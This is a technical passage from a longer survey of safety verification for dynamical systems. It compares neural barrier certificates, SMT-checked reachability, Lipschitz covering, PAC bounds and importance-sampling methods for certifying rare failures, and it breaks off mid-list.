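A neural network can represent more complicated safe sets than a low-degree polynomial. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the network on sampled states and then verify it over the whole state space. Only the verification has to be rigorous, so any method can produce the candidate certificate. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and logical solvers or the proof checker Lean verify them.

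Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. For any fixed set of active units, such a network is linear. The solver assigns a zero-or-one variable to each unit and searches for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. If it proves that none exists, the conditions hold everywhere. The value networks that Clement and colleagues mainly used have 64 units, so they can have up to 2⁶⁴ activation patterns. The solver can rule out many of these together, but the problem is NP-hard, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

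Yang and colleagues found that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours. They therefore train the network so that neighbouring states activate the same units, which reduces the number of linear pieces to check. Numerical solvers also tolerate small violations of their constraints, which makes the test stricter here because the certificate must meet its conditions with a margin before the solver reports that no counterexample exists.

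Clement and colleagues later verified certificates for five systems with two to six state variables. For the robot arm, the whole process took about 29 minutes on average, including 70 seconds for the final check. The verified set contained about 70% of the states from which the arm's controller was safe. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, it contained 45%, so a deterministic certificate can exclude many safe states. The proofs apply to a neural network trained to imitate the system's motion, and the system itself may behave differently.

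Bound propagation gives up exactness to gain speed. Over a small region of states, it encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network layer by layer, producing two linear functions that enclose the network's output at every state in the region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends the technique to the network's derivatives, which a barrier condition in continuous time requires. If the lower bound on the condition is never negative in a region, the whole region passes. Otherwise the method splits the region into smaller ones, where the lines fit more tightly. Vertovec and colleagues verified larger networks this way than logical solvers had. High dimensions remain difficult because halving every side of a d-dimensional box produces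 2^d smaller boxes.

### CARe, step by step

Solanki and colleagues check the Hamilton–Jacobi equation itself. Their method, Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe), uses an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that satisfy it or proves that there are none. They write the equation in a slightly different form:

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

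The minimum with zero has the same purpose as the term ℓ − V in the earlier form. A trained network satisfies the final-time condition and the equation only approximately, so the method sets a tolerance for the error in each, η₁ and η₂ respectively. Solanki and colleagues call these ε₁ and ε₂, but they limit numerical errors and are unrelated to the violation level ε, which limits the share of states that fail.

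The method then runs as a loop:

1. Train Ṽ on random states and times until the sampled errors stay below the tolerances. The training penalises the largest error in each batch as well as the average, because one bad region is enough to spoil the bound.
2. Ask the solver for any state and time at which |Ṽ(x, T) − ℓ(x)| > η₁ or |∂Ṽ/∂t + min{0, H}| > η₂.
3. If the solver finds one, continue training with 10% of the samples drawn near that point, and then ask again.
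4. If the solver proves that there is none, both tolerances hold over the entire domain.

Engineers call this pattern counterexample-guided synthesis. It turns two small local errors into a bound on the value function, as follows. Since min{0, H} is never positive, the second tolerance implies that ∂Ṽ/∂t ≥ −η₂. At a fixed state, Ṽ can therefore fall by at most η₂(T−t) between time t and the final time, when it is within η₁ of ℓ. So at every state and time,

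Ṽ(x, t) ≤ ℓ(x) + η₁ + η₂(T−t)

Now start a rollout from x at time t and always steer to raise Ṽ as fast as possible. Along this run, Ṽ changes at the rate ∂Ṽ/∂t + H, which is at least −η₂. By a later time τ it has fallen by at most η₂(τ−t). Putting this into the first inequality gives

ℓ(x(τ)) ≥ Ṽ(x, t) − η₁ − η₂(T−t)

The true value V(x, t) is the best that any steering can achieve, so it is at least as large as the right-hand side. A standard comparison argument for Hamilton–Jacobi equations gives the matching upper bound, and together they show that

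|V(x, t) − Ṽ(x, t)| ≤ η₁ + η₂(T−t)

Solanki and colleagues obtain the same result with a longer argument that uses two modified problems, in which the score rises or falls by η₂ per unit of time.

Let E = η₁ + η₂T be the bound at time zero. Every state with Ṽ(x, 0) ≤ −E lies in the backward reachable tube, so these states form an inner approximation of it. Every state with Ṽ(x, 0) > E lies outside the tube, so the states with Ṽ(x, 0) ≤ E form an outer approximation. The states with −E < Ṽ(x, 0) ≤ E remain undecided. The rollout argument also shows that the learned controller itself avoids failure from every state with Ṽ(x, 0) > E. If S consists of those states, F is empty, provided that the model is exact, the controller can react continuously and the runs stay inside the domain the solver checked.

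Solanki and colleagues' worked example is a double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a controlled force. Its state is a position and a velocity. They computed the set of states that it can reach within one unit of time from a disc of starting states, using a network with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. The first round of training took 837 seconds, and the loop then ran as follows:

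| Total tolerance E | Retraining | Solver time | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.30 | none | 1,367 s | proved |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | counterexample |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | proved |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | proved |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | counterexample |

Further training could not meet the last tolerance, so 0.243 was the best result. This bound is loose. The starting disc contains the states where x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 ≤ 0, and raising the cut-off from zero to 0.243 would enlarge its area by about 49%. The solver found counterexamples in minutes or less, but a proof took up to an hour and a half because the solver has to rule out counterexamples in every part of the domain.

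No algorithm can decide every formula that involves functions such as sine, so dReal, the solver in CARe, allows a small error tolerance set by the user. This tolerance can delay or prevent a proof, because dReal may report a spurious counterexample that leads the engineer to retrain the network unnecessarily. It does not make a completed proof wrong, because when dReal reports that no counterexample exists, the result also holds for the exact formula.

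### Training towards the safe side

CARe limits errors in both directions, although only a learned value that is too high is dangerous. Several groups therefore train networks towards a subsolution, a function W that satisfies two inequalities instead of the full equation:

W(x, t) ≤ ℓ(x) everywhere, and ∂W/∂t + H ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0

The rollout argument applies here with both tolerances set to zero. If W starts positive, steering to raise it keeps it from falling. The safety margin ℓ is always at least as large as W, so ℓ stays positive too. A subsolution can therefore be far below the true value without ever marking an unsafe state as safe.

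Jang and Xiao also prove that fitting the equation in the ordinary way tends to overestimate safety. In problems without disturbances, any function that has the right final values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere lies on or above the true value function. The equation can fail only at kinks, which have no volume, so random training points practically never land on them. Low training error on sampled points is therefore weak evidence that a learned safe set is safe.

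ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, guarantees the first inequality by building the network to subtract a positive amount from ℓ. It can only train the network towards the second inequality, and it aims for a margin μ to allow for error. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation lies between V − μ(T−t) and V, so that solution's safe set contains no unsafe states. The trained network is not the exact solution, and its safety has only been observed, not proved.

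In tests with the two aircraft, ConDR's learned value was at or below the true one at 96% of states in relative coordinates and 99% in the six-dimensional version, compared with 66% and 47% for ordinary DeepReach. But when the six-dimensional version started from states known to be safe, ConDR's controller still collided in 2.1% of runs against a simple pursuer and 7.8% against a learned one. With the three vehicles, about 3% of sampled points violated the inequalities, compared with 49% for DeepReach. The collision rate from states not verified as safe fell from 12.6% to 4.2%.

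Jang and Xiao's own method also trains a subsolution, and they explicitly claim no formal soundness for it. On a quadrotor with ten state variables, between 0.004% and 0.16% of rollouts from the claimed safe set ended in a collision, depending on how crowded the scene was. These rates were the lowest among the methods they compared, but in the most crowded scenes the network classified only 79% of a reference set of safe states as safe.

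A solver could in principle turn ConDR's observation into a proof. Givens and colleagues' theorem needs only a bound on the worst violation over all states and times, and CARe's solver computes bounds of this kind. The obstacle is the size of ConDR's network, which has three layers of 512 neurons, whereas CARe's had 16 neurons in total.

### How far proofs scale

The main objection to deterministic certificates is that they have worked only for small systems. *SCORE* (2026) compared methods for finding the states from which a system settles to rest, using linear systems of increasing size. Neural networks checked by SMT solvers failed beyond two dimensions and sum-of-squares programming reached its limit at 20, while a statistical method still ran at 500. These results reflect the limits of general-purpose tools more than the difficulty of the problem, because a stable linear system has a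 quadratic certificate that engineers can find by solving a single matrix equation. But deterministic tools have also struggled with nonlinear systems. Chaubey and colleagues cite an earlier test in which FOSSIL 2.0, which learns neural certificates and verifies them with a solver, ran for 10,000 seconds on versions of both their systems without finishing.

Special structure, such as monotonicity, can remove the limit. A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a monotone traffic model, for example, extra cars on one stretch of road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a monotone motorway traffic model with 1,000 state variables in 542 seconds. They also certified a monotone network of coupled oscillators with 13,659 state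 variables, modelled on an electrical power grid, in 787 seconds.

The unsafe set must have a similar property, so that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. A limit on traffic density meets this requirement. One run from the top corner of a box of states then shows whether every state in the box is safe, because no run that starts in the box rises above that one. Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. They train a network that can represent only monotone functions and check the certificate's conditions at the corners of finitely many boxes.

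The method needs a simulator but no equations. The oscillator network has 13,659 state variables and took only 13,666 simulator queries. If the system is monotone, the result is a proof, not an estimate from a random sample. On a population model, a rival method based on an SMT solver failed to converge within 12 hours at three dimensions. A method that used a Lipschitz constant ran out of memory at 50 dimensions.

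The sizes of system for which engineers have reported proofs therefore differ enormously:

| System | State variables | Method | Time |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Double integrator (Solanki and colleagues) | 2 | SMT solver | 3 hours |
| Turning vehicle (Chaubey and colleagues) | 5 | sum of squares, one barrier | 6 minutes |
| Robot arm (Clement and colleagues) | 6 | mixed-integer solver | 29 minutes |
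| Planar multirotor (Chaubey and colleagues) | 6 | sum of squares, one barrier | 114 minutes |
| Traffic network (Alavi and colleagues) | 1,000 | monotone certificate | 9 minutes |
| Oscillator network (Alavi and colleagues) | 13,659 | monotone certificate | 13 minutes |

The three vehicles lack the structure that the last two results depend on. Turning a vehicle that is heading along the x-axis increases θ but reduces its speed in the x-direction, so the system is not monotone. The unsafe set also fails the required condition, because raising one vehicle's p_x can move it out of a collision. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the condition on the unsafe set would still have to hold. Givens and colleagues tested their method on the three vehicles, but they had no true solution in nine dimensions to compare it with, and they bounded the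 network's error by sampling.

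## The case for combining samples with a smoothness bound

The binomial bound uses only whether each rollout failed and ignores its smallest safety margin, J(x). A run that stays well clear of every collision suggests that nearby starting states are safe too, and a Lipschitz constant L can turn that suggestion into a proof. Suppose that J changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states:

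|J(x) − J(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in S

If the rollout from x has margin J(x) > m, then every state y within distance m/L of x has J(y) ≥ J(x) − L‖x − y‖ > 0. One rollout therefore proves safety for a ball of states. If the balls around finitely many samples cover S, the failure region F is empty.

Combining samples with a smoothness bound L supports a deterministic safety claim, and the tester needs only a simulator and L, not the equations of motion. Without L, nothing connects the tested states to the untested ones, and no analysis of N random runs can rule out failure regions with probability much smaller than 1/N.

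### How many samples cover a set

Let S be a cube with sides of length a, divided into equal cells of side h with a sample at the centre of each. The corners of a cell are its farthest points from the centre, at a distance of h√d/2. This distance must not exceed m/L, so the number of samples is about

N ≈ (a√d · L / 2m)^d

With a = 2, L = 1 and m = 0.1, each ball has a radius of 0.1. In two dimensions, the grid needs 15 cells along each side, or 225 rollouts. In nine dimensions, it needs 30 cells along each side, or about 2 × 10¹³ rollouts. Better arrangements exist, but the balls' total volume must at least equal the cube's, so any arrangement needs at least 128 samples in two dimensions and 1.6 × 10¹¹ in nine. For ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the zero-failure rule needs 36,823 rollouts in both two and nine dimensions.

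Halving the margin, or doubling L, multiplies the number of samples by 4 in two dimensions and by 512 in nine. But margins vary across S. A state with a margin of 1 covers a ball ten times as wide as one with a margin of 0.1 does, and in nine dimensions that ball has a billion times the volume. A tester can therefore sample sparsely where the vehicles start far apart and densely near the edge of the set. States whose margin is almost zero would take too many samples to cover, so the tester has to leave them out of S.

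L can also be very large for a whole rollout. If one time step can increase the distance between two states by 10%, a hundred steps can increase it by a factor of almost 14,000. Most methods therefore apply the smoothness bound to a barrier condition, which concerns only one step.

That doesn't help with the three vehicles. Their controller switches abruptly between full left and full right turns, so L may not exist. Two starting states on opposite sides of a switch can be arbitrarily close together and still lead to very different runs.

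### Chosen grids and random draws

Samari and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a smoothness bound can give. The guarantee is deterministic if engineers place samples on a grid that covers the set and the system has no random disturbances. If they draw the samples at random, the guarantee no longer includes a violation level ε, but it still holds only with confidence 1−β because the draw may leave gaps. To use a grid, engineers must start the system from every chosen state, so this method mainly suits simulators.

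A simple calculation shows what random drawing costs. Divide S into M cells of equal volume, each so small that any two states in it are within m/L of each other. A sample anywhere in a cell then covers all of it. N uniform draws miss a given cell with probability (1−1/M)^N, so they miss at least one cell with probability at most M(1−1/M)^N. Setting this equal to β gives

N ≈ M ln(M/β)

The two-dimensional example needs 841 such cells and, with β = 10⁻¹⁶, about 36,600 random draws, compared with 225 samples on the grid. The tester can then claim with confidence 1−β that F is empty, and can drop β after checking that every cell contains a sample.

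Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) derive the same kind of claim from a PAC bound in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*. They fit a polynomial barrier so that every sampled state meets the barrier conditions with some slack s. Scenario theory then implies, with high confidence, that the states with less slack than s have a probability mass of at most ε.

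Now suppose that some state violates a condition outright. Because the conditions change at a rate of at most L, every state within s/L of it must have less slack than s. A violation is therefore always surrounded by a ball of near-violations. If a ball of that radius has a mass greater than ε, the PAC bound rules it out, and so no state violates the conditions. Let r(ε) be the radius at which every ball has a mass of at least ε. The certificate is valid if

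s ≥ L · r(ε)

Under uniform sampling, a ball's mass is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the number of samples required again grows roughly as (L/s)^d.

Salamati and colleagues tested the method on a model of three connected rooms with random temperature disturbances. The rooms start at 17 to 18°C, and the aim is to show they don't reach 29°C within three time steps (15 minutes). The barrier is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe region, and its expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of reaching the unsafe region within three steps is therefore at most (1 + 3c)/λ.

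Using 6 million sampled states and 400 random disturbances for each, the rooms were certified at 99% confidence to stay safe with a probability of at least 0.80. The bound is very cautious. The model has no heating and the surroundings are at 10°C, so the rooms have practically no chance of warming by 11 degrees in a quarter of an hour.

### A barrier function built on triangles

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, avoid the confidence level by measuring the gaps between samples. Their data are single transitions, each with a sampled state, the control applied and the next state. They join neighbouring samples into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, simplices. The barrier function h is linear on each triangle, so its values at the samples determine it everywhere. A ReLU neural network can represent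 the same function, but working with the corner values lets an optimiser impose strict constraints on them.

With signs chosen so that h is zero or positive in the safe set, the condition at every corner x of triangle i is

h(next state from x) > γᵢ h(x) + b · L · cᵢ

Here b is the steepest slope of h, L is the Lipschitz constant of the system's motion over one step, and cᵢ is the length of the triangle's longest side. The last term accounts for the unsampled states. A state inside the triangle is at most cᵢ from each corner, so its next state is at most L·cᵢ from each corner's next state, and h differs by at most b·L·cᵢ between the two. Since h is linear on the triangle, its value at an interior state is a weighted average of the corner values. The corner conditions therefore guarantee that h(next state) ≥ γᵢ h(x) throughout the triangle.

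Each triangle has its own nonnegative factor γᵢ. The condition doesn't matter outside the safe set, where h is negative and a large γᵢ makes it easy to meet. The optimiser chooses γᵢ and h together, and their product makes the problem non-convex. Strong and colleagues instead solve a series of convex problems, first reducing the violations of the condition to zero and then enlarging the safe set. If the violations never reach zero, the method produces no certificate.

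The method was tested only on systems with two state variables. A nonlinear system with L = 4.05 needed 10,201 transitions, sampled on a grid with a spacing of 0.02 over a square of side 2. Although the error in the next state could reach 0.11 at that spacing, the certified set was still larger than one computed from the system's equations and a standard stability function. With nine state variables, the same 101 points per axis would require about 10¹⁸ samples, as many as a classical grid solver needs.

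Earlier methods used the largest gap anywhere in the data, so they needed dense samples everywhere. A triangulation uses the local gap, which should save samples where the condition is easy to meet. But in Strong and colleagues' own test on a linear system, adding points only where the optimiser needed them took 453 transitions, compared with 441 for a uniform grid. Constructing the triangles is also difficult in high dimensions. Standard algorithms work poorly above six dimensions, although Strong and colleagues cite recent ones that reach 17.

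The error term also excludes some systems completely. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the error term requires the next state to lie strictly inside the set. A frictionless pendulum can't meet this requirement because its motion preserves area in the state space, so no set can shrink into its own interior. The pendulum has many safe sets, but this method can't certify any of them.

### What removing the violation level costs

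In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) compared their own PAC certificate with the Lipschitz method of Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues (2023), which applies the argument about balls of near-violations to systems without random disturbances. To obtain the PAC certificate, Rickard and colleagues train a neural barrier on whole trajectories and count how many of them were needed to determine the result. The violation level ε depends on that count, the number of samples and β, but not directly on the dimension. With 1,000 trajectories, ε was 0.019 for a system with eight state variables.

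The table adds a second comparison, from *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025). The Lipschitz method's safety claim covers every starting state, so it has no ε.

| System | d | Lipschitz samples | Lipschitz confidence | PAC samples | PAC ε | PAC confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Electric motor | 2 | 257,149 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
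| Jet engine | 2 | 257,149 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.99 |
| Four-variable test system | 4 | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻³⁰ | 1,000 | 0.02039 | 1 − 10⁻⁵ |

In two dimensions, either method is a reasonable choice. The Lipschitz method took about 12 minutes to compute the motor certificate and the PAC method took about a second, but the PAC certificate allows one in a hundred starting states to fail. The difference in data is also smaller than the sample counts suggest, because a Lipschitz sample is a single transition and a PAC sample is a whole trajectory. A trajectory in Rickard and colleagues' main benchmark has 100 steps, so 1,000 trajectories of that length contain 100,000 transitions.

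By the zero-failure rule, a PAC test that used the larger number of samples, 257,149 rollouts, and saw no failures would support ε = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ at the same confidence. An engineer with that budget can either show that the failure region is at most about one part in 56,000 or claim that there is no failure region, but the second claim depends on L.

In four dimensions, 10¹⁹ samples are too few for the Lipschitz guarantee to be useful. The theorem's lower bound on the confidence is only 10⁻³⁰, so the certificate could almost always be wrong. This doesn't show that the system is unsafe or that the barrier is invalid.

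Only the PAC method still works when some starting states fail, but its certificate may then be loose. Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe region of their benchmark until about 1.3% of trajectories failed. Their neural certificate gave ε = 0.387 after nine hours of computation, while counting failures directly gave 0.038 in about four seconds.

PAC methods sometimes need a Lipschitz constant too. A simulator records a continuous motion only at certain times, and a collision could occur between those times. Rickard and colleagues' continuous-time method therefore tightens the barrier condition by an amount that depends on the time step, the speed of the system and two Lipschitz constants. This takes much less computation than covering the state space because time has only one dimension.

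In the three-vehicle problem, two vehicles can approach each other at a speed of at most 1.2. If the simulator checks their separation every 0.01 time units, no moment is more than 0.005 from a check, so the separation can never be more than 0.006 below its value at the nearest check. A separation above 0.256 at every check therefore rules out a collision at a distance of 0.25. Here L comes from the known speed limit, so nobody has to estimate it.

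### When L is itself an estimate

For an unknown system, L is often also estimated from data. Strong and colleagues assume L is known and justify this by citing methods that estimate it. Salamati and colleagues describe a common method by Wood and Zhang. It computes the slopes between pairs of sampled states and takes the largest, then fits an extreme-value distribution to such maxima and uses the distribution's upper limit as L. No slope can exceed the true L, so the largest is a lower bound. The fitted limit is meant to correct for this, but it can still be too low.

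An estimate of L that is too low makes every ball too large. If the true L is three times the estimate, the balls that can be proven safe have a third of the claimed radius. Each covers 11% of the claimed volume in two dimensions and 0.005% in nine. The stated confidence doesn't account for this error, because the theorem takes L as given.

The tester is also most likely to underestimate L when the samples have missed a small failure region, which is when the error does the most harm. Suppose a small failure region lies among sampled states with wide margins. J must fall steeply around it, for instance from 0.1 to below zero over a distance of 0.01, a slope of more than 10. Samples that miss the region will probably miss the slope too. The tester then estimates a low L from the gentle slopes elsewhere, and the balls cover the failure region as if it were safe. Estimating L from the same samples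 therefore adds little evidence against the rare failures that the method is supposed to exclude.

The three-room certificate depended on an estimate of this kind. Salamati and colleagues used L = 1.5, for which the theorem required a slack of 0.394, and they had 0.46. A true L above about 1.75, only 17% higher, would have invalidated the proof. The example's equations are known, so the estimate can be checked. The condition on the barrier's expected change from one step to the next has a slope below 1 everywhere, so 1.5 was high enough for that condition.

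The value of L was too low for the conditions on the barrier's own values, to which the theorem also applies it. The published polynomial has a slope of about 4.7 when all three rooms are at 30°C. The conclusion still holds because these conditions don't involve the unknown motion, so anyone can check them directly on the polynomial, which satisfies them.

No finite L is valid for Rickard and colleagues' four-variable system if the state space includes states with x₁ = 0. One variable changes at each step by 0.001 times the square root of |x₁|, and the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero. An estimator would almost certainly return a finite number anyway, because this term's slope exceeds 1 only when |x₁| is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

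The alternative is a deliberately high bound, which requires many more samples. *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) derives one for a single heated room. The bound had to allow for every barrier that the optimiser might choose, and came to L = 2,160. This required 1,018,779 sampled states for a system with one state variable. The barrier that the optimiser found has a slope of at most about 3.1, for which roughly 1,500 states would have been enough. An L that is 700 times too high requires about 700 times as many samples in one dimension and over 300 million times as many in three.

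Some systems have a better source for L, such as a physical speed limit or, in randomized smoothing of neural classifiers, a function built to have a known smoothness. Where L has to be estimated, random samples still give a bound if the estimate is wrong. The PAC bound in the three-room example doesn't depend on L, so the barrier conditions fail on a mass of at most 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the states either way. This does not by itself bound the mass of F, since many runs could pass through the same small region. Samples on a fixed grid don't give the PAC bound, because they were not drawn at random.

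## The case for searching for rare failures and weighting the samples

Lin and Bansal ran a million extra rollouts from their certified three-vehicle set, and only about five failed. Testers can use their samples better if they have some idea where the failures are. They often do, because failures tend to cluster near the edge of the claimed set or wherever a learned value function fits badly. Testers can search for the failure region first, draw many of the certifying samples from it, and then correct the result for the bias this introduces.

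DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial systems, calls this workflow "find, target, certify" in its article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The article argues that finding no failures in a sample can be misleading, because ordinary testing may miss the improbable conditions in which the worst failures occur.

### Importance sampling

The correction is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the density of the sampling distribution P. The tester draws states from another distribution Q, the proposal, whose density q(x) is higher where failures seem likely. The mass of F is the integral of p over F, and multiplying and dividing by q doesn't change it:

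P(F) = ∫_F p(x) dx = ∫_F [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The last expression is an average over rollouts drawn from Q, where a safe rollout counts as zero and a failure counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x). If Zᵢ is the weighted result of the i-th rollout, the mean Z̄ of the N results is an unbiased estimate of P(F), provided that q is positive throughout F.

Suppose F has mass 10⁻⁶ and lies inside a suspect region G with mass 10⁻⁴. If the tester takes half the draws from G and half from all of S, about one draw in 200 fails instead of one in a million, and each failure has a weight of about 1/5,000. With 100,000 rollouts, the tester gets about 500 failures and can estimate P(F) to within about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need 500 million rollouts for the same precision, and with 100,000 it would probably find no failures.

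The best proposal draws only from F, in proportion to p. Every rollout then fails and has weight P(F), so the estimate has no variance. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing P(F), but a search can approximate it. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, tried this on a simple runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. They trained a search policy on 25,000 samples and then drew ten million weighted ones. Their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure.

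The weights can also ruin an estimate. The variance of a single weighted result is

Var(Z) = ∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx − P(F)²

which becomes very large if q is tiny in some part of F where p is not. A failure there is unlikely to appear in the sample, but if one does, its enormous weight swamps everything else.

### From an estimate to a certificate

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn the weighted estimate into a PAC certificate. Their search uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function from a few observed values and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Here it predicts whether a state fails, with 1 for failure and 0 for safety. Some of the test states are random, so that the search doesn't get stuck in one place. Otherwise the next state to test is the one with the lowest value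 of

|prediction − 0.5| − κ × uncertainty

A prediction near 0.5 indicates the boundary between safe and failing states. The constant κ controls how strongly the search favours these uncertain states. After the search, Dietrich and colleagues enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, a region with flat sides, and use the uniform distribution over it to target failures.

The certifying samples come from a mixture. With probability α the tester draws from the targeted distribution, whose density is s(x), and otherwise from P:

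q(x) = α s(x) + (1−α) p(x)

Since q(x) is never less than (1−α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1−α), which is 2 when α = 0.5. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the same precaution when estimating how often language models make rare errors.

The binomial bound no longer applies, because failures now have different weights. Dietrich and colleagues use an empirical Bernstein inequality instead, which bounds the mean of a limited random quantity using the variance observed in the sample. With V̂ for the sample variance of the weighted results, it gives, with confidence 1−β,

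P(F) ≤ Z̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N−1)(1−α))

This is the formula that their proof derives. The theorem as printed has the last term under the square root by mistake.

The bound holds no matter how well the search worked, as long as the tester fixes the proposal before drawing the certifying samples. A poor Gaussian process only makes the bound looser.

The first test was an adaptive cruise control system, in which a car must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. The candidate safe set was based on braking at 8 m/s², but the simulations allowed only 3 m/s². The resulting failures occupied a thin region near the edge of the set, with a mass of 0.00845. As N grew, the gap between the weighted bound and the true mass shrank roughly as 1/N, while the gap for the binomial bound shrank as 1/√N.

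At first the bound shrinks at the faster rate of 1/N, because its last term dominates. But some draws from the mixture always fall outside F, so V̂ never reaches zero and the square-root term eventually dominates. At α = 0.5 and β = 10⁻³, this would happen after about a million samples even with a perfect search.

The second test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The quadrotor had to rise above 0.92 metres within the first second, stay above that height, and remain below 1.5 metres for five seconds. With a million rollouts and β = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, compared with a true mass of about 0.0137. The Gaussian process missed some failures, and Dietrich and colleagues chose a low α of 0.15 to allow for its errors. The search was easier than most searches over 12 variables, because only the variables related to height affected the result.

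### The bound when failures are very rare

Neither of these failure regions was particularly rare. A plain test of the quadrotor with a million rollouts would already show about 13,700 failures. The weighted bound does much worse when failures are scarce, because its last term doesn't depend on what the sample contains. If no rollout fails, the first two terms vanish and the bound is

7 ln(2/β)/(3(N−1)) × 1/(1−α)

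At α = 0.5 and β = 10⁻³, the weighted bound is about 35.5/N, which is about five times worse than the zero-failure rule's 6.9/N. A factor of 2 comes from the cap on the weights, a factor of 7/3 from the inequality's constant, and a factor of about 1.1 from using ln(2/β) instead of ln(1/β).

Finding failures doesn't remove this term. In the example with a suspect region G, 100,000 rollouts estimated a mass of 10⁻⁶ to within a few per cent, but the certified bound at the same α and β would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 360 times the estimate. A plain test with 100,000 rollouts and no failures would certify 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. At these settings, even a perfect search gives a tighter bound only if plain sampling would have found at least about 100 failures. For the three vehicles, which have a failure rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, finding that many would take about 20 million plain rollouts.

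A simpler bound recovers part of the loss. Since q(x) is at least (1−α)p(x), the mass of F under P is at most 1/(1−α) times its mass under Q. The tester can apply the binomial bound to the unweighted failure count and multiply it by 1/(1−α). At α = 0.5, a sample without failures gives a bound only twice as large as the plain bound. The tester must choose between the two bounds before seeing the data, or split β between them.

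Some loss is unavoidable because only the ordinary draws test the part of S that the search classified as safe. If the search missed a region of mass 10⁻⁶, a million rollouts at α = 0.5 include only half a million ordinary draws that could hit it. The probability that they all miss is 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a million plain rollouts.

### What a failure search can miss

Without the ordinary draws, missing a failure region can make the estimate badly wrong without the data showing it. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a single normally distributed variable with a failure region on each side. Suppose a system fails when the variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is above 4 or below −3. A search finds only the upper region, and the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4. The estimate settles near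 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of the upper region, but the true failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻³, about 44 times higher. Only about one draw in a trillion lands below −3, so the sample variance looks small and repeated tests give similar estimates.

A mixture with α = 0.5 would reveal the mistake quickly, because about seven of 10,000 rollouts would fail on the lower side, each with a weight close to 2. Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier that, under a geometric condition on the failure region, never labels a failing case as safe. Its predicted failure region then contains the real one, so importance sampling on the larger region estimates an upper bound on the failure probability.

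Falsification searches for any failing run, while adaptive stress testing, the method behind Lipkis and Agogino's runway example, searches for the most likely one. It trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the disturbances, rewarding it for choosing probable ones, getting closer to failure and reaching it. Lipkis and Agogino also tried it on ACAS sXu, a collision avoidance system for small drones. The agent controlled the pilots' turns, climbs and accelerations, and brought two drones within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other in 97% of runs. That figure measures how good the search was at causing failures, not the probability of a near collision in ordinary flight.

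Weighting such results is also harder when the randomness is in the disturbances, because a run's weight is the product of its weights at each time step. A mixture that uses the original distribution half the time caps each step's weight at 2, but the cap for a 20-step run is about a million. Lipkis and Agogino mix in the original distribution at each step, and their later work uses another sampling method to avoid unstable weights.

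*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology and its route to regulatory approval, notes that stress tests and estimates of failure probability give no guarantees because they don't necessarily cover every scenario. This rules out a deterministic guarantee, but samples from a fixed proposal distribution with capped weights still support a PAC certificate, although the bound may be loose.

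### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids the need for an explicit proposal. It breaks one rare event into a series of more likely ones, using the smallest margin J(x) from each rollout. Choose decreasing cut-offs c₁ > c₂ > … > c_n = 0, and let Fᵢ be the states in S with J(x) ≤ cᵢ. Each set contains the next, and the last one is F, so

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_n given F_{n−1})

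If each factor is 0.1, six levels are enough to reach a mass of 10⁻⁶. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) recommends setting the cut-offs during the run so that each factor has a fixed value between 0.1 and 0.3. The procedure is:

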